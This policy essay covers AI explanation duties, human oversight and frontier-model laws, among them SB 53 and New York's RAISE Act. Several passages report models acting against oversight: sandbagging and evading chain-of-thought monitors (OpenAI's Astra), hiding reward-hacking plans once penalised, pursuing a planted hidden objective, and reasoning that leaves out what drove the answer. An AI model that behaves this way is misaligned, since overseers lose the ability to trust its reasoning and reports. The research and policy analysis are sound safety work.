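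A duty to give reasons could also face a challenge. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute and were "operationally infeasible". The first complaint has some force against a duty to give reasons, since legislators had the 2024 wording in front of them and left it out. But the 2026 act requires the attorney general to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". A notice that leaves out why the decision went against the person seems unlikely to meet that aim.

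Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that lenders at the October hearing were also concerned that state notices would duplicate or contradict federal ones. The act partly deals with this, because a federal credit notice counts if it also meets Colorado's requirements. A business can withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it is doing so. This is weaker than the EU rule, under which a regulator or court checks the trade secret claim.

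South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that screen loan applicants. It requires companies to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining a system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. The duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible". A company with an opaque model could argue that this excuses it, whereas US credit law would forbid the company from using such a model to refuse a loan. Under the Basic Act, affected people should be able to get an explanation, but this is a general principle. Koreans have a firmer right under their privacy law, which since March 2024 has let them ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

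### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A lender can easily meet the EU standard with the scorecard above, because the points add up to the total and anyone can check the sum. But many lenders use models in which hundreds of inputs interact, so they need a second method to estimate how much each input contributed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods often give different answers about which inputs mattered most, and that people who use these methods tend to choose between them by rules of thumb.

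The lender can avoid part of this difficulty by stating what would have changed the result. It can change the input, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. But many different changes might reverse a refusal, and the lender decides which one to report.

Large language models are harder to explain because they can write a convincing reason for almost any output. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and several experiments in 2025 found that it often does not. An employer may be tempted to copy a chain of thought into a rejection letter, even though it may not give the real reason for the decision.

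In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models usually argued for the answer as if they had reached it independently.

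Tests with planted hints are artificial, and failure rates are much lower without the hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that consistently says yes to both, with a different justification each time, is probably rationalising a tendency to say yes. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the planted-hint test and almost perfectly on this one, so there is no single rate at which its explanations are false.

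The experiment closest to a consequential decision was about hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave language models CVs that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic context, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black and female candidates over white and male ones. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex, so a rejected candidate who read it would have found no sign of the bias.

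The results are less bleak for complicated tasks. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to use. The models then nearly always showed those steps in their reasoning, apparently because they could not do the work without writing it down. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring an AI agent that is planning a long attack, but less helpful to job applicants, because a model can prefer one name to another without writing out any steps.

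All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none tested a lender's or employer's own system. They do show that a company cannot meet a duty to give the real reasons for a decision by asking the language model that made it. The company would have to change the facts of the case and see whether the decision changes, as the researchers did.

### Reading the reasoning of frontier models

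Companies that build frontier models also use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably an observer, usually another AI model, can detect misbehaviour by reading this text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

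OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. The accompanying technical report calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

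The news site Forkast puts the model's ability to control its own reasoning at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, and calls the rise an improvement. However, the rise makes oversight harder, because a model that can control what its reasoning contains can also leave things out.

OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. It found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because OpenAI ran the tests on its own model.

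Part of the concern is about Astra's design. It uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times before writing anything, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because competitors might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

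No major statute on frontier models requires developers to make them interpretable or sets a minimum level of monitorability. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework even if nobody understands the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions transparency into chains of thought only as an example of an emerging safety measure that companies may choose. The European Commission can inspect models, but this power does not require developers to make them understandable to inspectors.

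### Should the law require interpretability?

Supporters of such a duty can point out that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it, and that examining its internal workings offers a separate check. Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data, and they all found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

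Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment provides another argument. They found the directions inside the models that represented race and sex and neutralised them, which cut the gap in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test. Instructing the models not to discriminate had been much less reliable. Access to the models' internal workings therefore helped to fix a bias that did not appear in the models' own explanations.

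The most serious objection to requiring explanations is that developers cannot yet provide them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they could have found only a small part of the mechanism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the strongest advocates of interpretability research, yet he wrote in April 2025 that mandating it made no sense at that stage because nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use it.

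This rules out a duty to understand a whole model, but some narrower duties remain possible. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and compared it with Sol's, so a law could at least require developers to run such tests, publish the results and let an outsider repeat them. Requiring a minimum score would be riskier. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training for reasoning that revealed its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. A developer under pressure to produce clean reasoning could unintentionally train a model to do the same. Any legal standard would therefore have to reward reasoning that reveals misconduct, by testing whether monitors catch known misconduct rather than counting how often the reasoning looks bad.

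Lenders would probably lose little accuracy by using transparent models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that simple models usually match opaque ones on data that fit in a table, and her team at Duke University built a transparent model for a credit-scoring competition that was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. But no transparent substitute exists for a frontier model. A rule against looped designs could make frontier models slower or less capable, and a developer in a country without the rule would gain an advantage.

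Trade secrets are a weaker objection. The EU court's solution is to have a judge or regulator see the disputed material in private, and this could also work for frontier models. Theft is the harder problem, because a copy of a frontier model's weights on an insecure government computer would be a target for criminals and foreign states. Inspectors could avoid this risk by working on the developer's premises.

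### Testing whether disclosure is enough

For individual decisions, a randomised trial could test fairly directly whether explanations help people more than disclosure alone. A lender or regulator could send some refused applicants a general notice that AI was used, others a list of the main factors in the decision, and others a statement of what would have changed the result. Researchers would count how many people in each group found an error, challenged the decision and won, or qualified for a loan within a year. Errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. In 2012 the FTC found that about 5% of consumers had mistakes in their credit reports serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. If the general notice worked as well as the others, the case for a duty to give reasons would rest on respect for the applicant rather than on better outcomes.

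The trial would also need to check whether the reasons were true. For a sample of refusals, an auditor could change the factor that the lender named, run the model again and record how often the result changed as the explanation implied. Regulators could do this without publishing the model. If the stated reasons regularly failed this test, further duties to explain would produce more letters with false reasons, and money would be better spent on auditing the models.

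For frontier models, the best evidence on whether disclosure can substitute for explanation would come from repeating Anthropic's auditing experiment on a larger scale. Four teams and one model are too few, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it is impossible to tell how much interpretability contributed. The new experiment would plant different flaws in many models and give some teams only the documents that current laws require, others access to the model's chain of thought, and others the weights without the training data. Disclosure would be an adequate substitute if the teams with only the documents found nearly as many of the dangerous flaws as the other teams.

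## Human autonomy in decisions, persuasion and control of systems

Human autonomy has three senses here: having a say in decisions about oneself, freedom from manipulation, and human control of AI systems. The first requires more than an explanation, because an applicant who learns why a lender refused her still needs someone with the power to change the decision. Legislatures have mostly dealt with the three in separate laws, which differ considerably in whom they protect.

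### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR is the broadest limit on automated decisions now in force. Organisations may make a consequential decision about a person by machine alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has a right to human review. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must obey it even if nobody objects.

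Most disputes are about the word "solely". European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token check by an employee is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review was little more than symbolic.

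Article 22 still gives companies an incentive to use a weak human check, because if the check passes the legal test, the applicant loses her right to demand a better one.

Some governments want to loosen the limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, if companies tell people about them and offer human review on request.

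In the United States, most state privacy statutes let consumers opt out of profiling used in consequential decisions. This right covers much less than the similar one in Article 22. Most of these statutes do not count employees or job applicants as consumers, and many exempt banks, so the right rarely applies to decisions about jobs and loans. Within these limits, Minnesota gives its residents more rights than most states. Since July 2025, they have been able to question a result, find out what they could have done to get a different one, correct wrong data and have the decision reconsidered.

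California's rules on automated decisions cover workers. A business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. An appeal is probably more useful to most people than an opt-out, because an applicant has to opt out before she knows whether the automated system would have led to an approval. But an appeal only helps if she notices that something went wrong and finds the time to object, and if the reviewer is willing to overturn the decision.

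### California's law on firing by algorithm

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

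The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the result. On request, the employer must describe the worker's data that the system used.

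Requiring corroboration is better than requiring a signature, because the reviewer has to point to evidence. But the statute lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because her scanner recorded too few parcels. Interviewing her supervisor might reveal that the scanner was broken. But the manager reviewing the recommendation could instead reopen the scanner log, see the same low number, and corroborate the decision in good faith.

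The act does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so an employer could say that the score was one factor among many. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Putting the burden of proof on the employer matters in practice because the worker cannot see how her manager reached the decision.

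Enforcement is weaker. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors bring the cases. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that let workers sue for damages themselves. They also replaced workers' right to a copy of 12 months of their data with a right to a description of it, and changed "worker" to "employee" throughout. The last change excludes most people who work through apps, so the drivers who won in Amsterdam would have no claim under California's act.

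Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected to requiring notices from businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using a system. The narrower law that California enacted protects employees when they stand to lose the most, but it does not protect an applicant whom a model rejects before any person reads her CV.

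### Persuasion and manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company meant no harm, because it covers systems with this effect as well as those with this aim. A second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour harmfully by exploiting their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

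These rules suit hidden tricks better than they suit an AI system that argues well, and the best evidence suggests that AI's advantage is now in arguing well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford led the research. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

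Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, while AI models moved them almost 14 points more. The researchers then gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to donate about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to donate about 7 pence more.

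The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation correlated closely with its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

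Article 5 probably would not apply to most of this persuasion. The AI gave people arguments openly, and a changed opinion on a policy question is unlikely to count as significant harm. A campaign that knowingly fed people false claims would come closer to deception but would still have to cause significant harm. Laws that rely mainly on disclosure also have a problem, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

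Limiting the length and speed of replies would have removed the AI's advantage in the experiment, but would also make useful assistants worse. A duty to keep false claims out of political or commercial persuasion would be better targeted, but someone would have to decide what is false, and few people would trust a government to do that during an election.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. One conversation probably does little lasting damage to anyone's autonomy. Talking to the same system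 every evening may do more, although the experiments did not test this.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, partner or relative and keep up the relationship over time. New York's law has applied to them since November 2025, and California's SB 243 since January 2026. China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026.

| | California, SB 243 | New York | China |
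|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Notice of AI if users could be misled; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours | Notice of AI at the start and every three hours | Notice of AI; a reminder of time spent every two hours |
| Self-harm | Published protocol | Protocol | Intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | No special rules | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 |
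| Fostering dependence | No general rule | No general rule | Prohibited |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); orders to stop the service |

The main difference for autonomy is in the row on dependence. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that requirement and kept the reminders and the suicide protocol. New York's law also relies on telling users that they are talking to an AI and responding when they are in danger. In both states, a company can still design a companion chatbot that makes an adult feel guilty for logging off.

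The Chinese rules apply to the product's design. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater to users so excessively that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer, and must not use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), prohibits providers from making it a service goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. If users ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

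Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond its earlier focus on content controls. It warned that the effect would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants, education and general question-answering, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. It could be read as either covering or excluding a general assistant that a lonely user treats as a friend.

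The fines are trivial for a large technology company, but other sanctions are stronger. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list, suspending or removing them. Providers must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

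In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "embedded values and procedural defence", 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared the Chinese draft with the two American laws. She argues that the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship they want and accept the consequences, with legal intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach starts from the user's vulnerability. The contrast is fair for adults, but it does not fit California's special rules for minors well.

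China's stronger protection has a drawback that Xin's contrast does not show. Providers have to monitor users' most private conversations to notice when someone is becoming dependent or suicidal. The same rules require chatbots to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid content that endangers the "honour" of the state. They therefore protect users from being steered by companies but keep the government in control of what a companion chatbot may say about politics.

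### Who must be able to stop a system

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and monitor it. They must also be able to override it and halt it safely through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya).

The provider builds these controls, but Article 26 requires the deployer to assign them to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system must therefore appoint someone who can switch it off, and the seller must have made this possible.

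The AI Act is much less definite about when someone has to intervene. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that it presents a serious enough risk, and oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. No article sets a response time. If a system screens 10,000 benefit claims an hour and an official looks at the results at the end of an eight-hour day, a fault may affect 80,000 claims before she sees it, even though she can stop the system at any time.

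Only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist, has a more specific rule. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match can do the most harm.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may not cover an AI agent that handles a company's email and software, even if the agent acts faster than anyone can follow. Laws on catastrophic risk address the separate danger that developers lose control of a frontier model.

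The AI Act also names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and requires providers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that focusing on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if the provider's manual warns about the bias, the deployer still decides how many cases a reviewer gets per hour and whether her manager complains when she overrules the system.

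### Whether human review works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that nearly all assumed people could perform this oversight, but that research mostly showed they could not.

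In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for a range of jobs. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was severely biased towards one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. A human who approves the shortlist is therefore a poor safeguard against a biased hiring model, although these participants were not professional recruiters and their jobs were not at stake.

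A reviewer can even make a good system worse. If the system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches one error in five removes 10 errors. But if she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 59. If she instead caught 46% of the errors, as the most experienced radiologists did, the total would fall to about 46. Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers miss errors and how often they overturn correct decisions, and hardly any law requires companies to measure either.

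Green's more serious charge is that a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool that it could not defend on its own merits, put an official's name on each result and blame the official when something goes wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on denials of more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

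Defenders of human review reply that these are failures of bad review, and that reviewers with training, time and authority do better. The evidence on training alone is discouraging. In a trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with help from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice contained none.

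There is better evidence for giving people the authority to overrule a system and independent information to check it against. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the risk model show some wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were more likely to overrule the model when its score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and overruling the score was an ordinary part of their work. One hotline is not conclusive, but the study shows that people can catch a machine's mistakes in a real job with serious consequences.

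Lawmakers could require reviewers to look at evidence that the system did not use, which SB 947 permits but does not require. They could also have deployers test their reviewers, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A lender, for example, could add known errors to the review queue and report how many its staff caught. A low rate of overruling is weak evidence of poor oversight by itself, because the system might be accurate, but a reviewer who misses most of the planted errors is not providing oversight.

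Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its form of human oversight will work. Under his proposal, an agency that cannot show both should not use the algorithm. This is a better rule than adding a reviewer without evidence that the review will work, but it would be expensive for small agencies, and the research they would need often does not exist yet.

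### Protection under other names

The federal count found few documents on the loss of human agency, but counts like it miss some protections because legislators rarely use the word "autonomy" when they write them. SB 947 uses the word once, for the machine's autonomy, when it defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The rest of the text is about discipline, notices and corroboration.

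Other California laws are similar:

- AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. National Law Review describes it as a limit on workplace surveillance.
- AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. It reads as a rule about medical practice.
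- SB 1120, in force since 2025, requires a licensed clinician to decide when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. It is part of insurance law.
- SB 243 protects users from some of the effects of emotional dependence, but its most detailed duties concern suicide and children.

Protecting autonomy under a more familiar name helps a bill to pass. A legislator who would not vote for "autonomy" may well vote to protect children or to stop a computer from firing people, and agencies already know how to enforce labour and consumer law. But the protection then extends only as far as the older field of law. Labour law covers employees, so SB 947 leaves out a driver who loses his account because of a fraud-detection model. Child-safety rules end at 18, so they do not cover an adult in California who becomes dependent on an AI companion, though he can still expect a notice that it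 is artificial and a protocol in case he becomes suicidal.

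## Catastrophic risk in frontier AI laws

Laws on catastrophic risk name it explicitly and specify how many casualties or how much damage counts, whereas laws that protect autonomy mostly use other terms. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on catastrophic risk. The European Union regulates a broader "systemic risk", and South Korea imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation.

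### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), was the first US bill of this kind to reach a governor. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol that an outsider could check, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and switching off every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

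The bill's central rule was a prohibition. Developers could not release a model, or use it for anything except training, testing or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Critical harms included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
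- the same level of harm from acts that would be crimes if a person committed them, where the model acted with limited human oversight;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that just met the $100 million test, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

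Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

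The second objection is weak against a law about catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if nearly everyone uses it to write emails. The first objection is stronger, but the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same compute threshold.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and SB 1047 as a stricter version. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

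Large developers have most of the duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they then apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

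Every frontier developer must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a developer's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was injured or killed. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

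Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exception is sensible because developers might otherwise avoid running such tests.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, and only the attorney general can seek them. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue must still report incidents, though it faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. The attorney general might be able to use general business law instead.

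The bill lost one of its stronger provisions, mandatory audits from 2030, before it became law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, the 2030 date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

### The definition applied to a case

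SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two levels of harm. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The second is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
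2. It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a developer's tests show that an AI agent built on its model could attack a city's water-treatment software without supervision. The developer expects that one attack would seriously injure 51 people and cause $200 million of damage. This risk just meets the definition, because the attack would seriously injure more than 50 people and unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list.

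Now suppose it expects 50 serious injuries and $900 million of damage. This falls just outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because neither figure exceeds its limit and the law does not add them together. Most people would still think it worse overall than the previous case.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people and requires both the level of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. A model that escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody is therefore not a catastrophic risk by itself, although the escape may be good evidence of one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead gives the threshold as "50 or more" people and lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the level of harm.

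The human-oversight condition excludes many more kinds of cases than the figures do. If a criminal gang directed the attack on the water plant and approved each step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition however many people it injured, because the model would be working under human supervision. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, but SB 53 covers a model's help to human attackers only if the attack involves one of the listed weapons.

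The law also excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form and lawful activity of the federal government. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, even if an AI-generated rumour caused a bank's shares to lose $5 billion in value.

### New York drops its ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It forbade large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and a second act replaced almost all of its text in March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

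The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It no longer bans dangerous releases. According to JD Supra, the original act allowed injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The amended act lowers these caps to $1 million and $3 million respectively and does not provide for injunctions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

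New York is still stricter than California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas California requires them to describe how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers will fund, can write regulations and consider further reporting duties.

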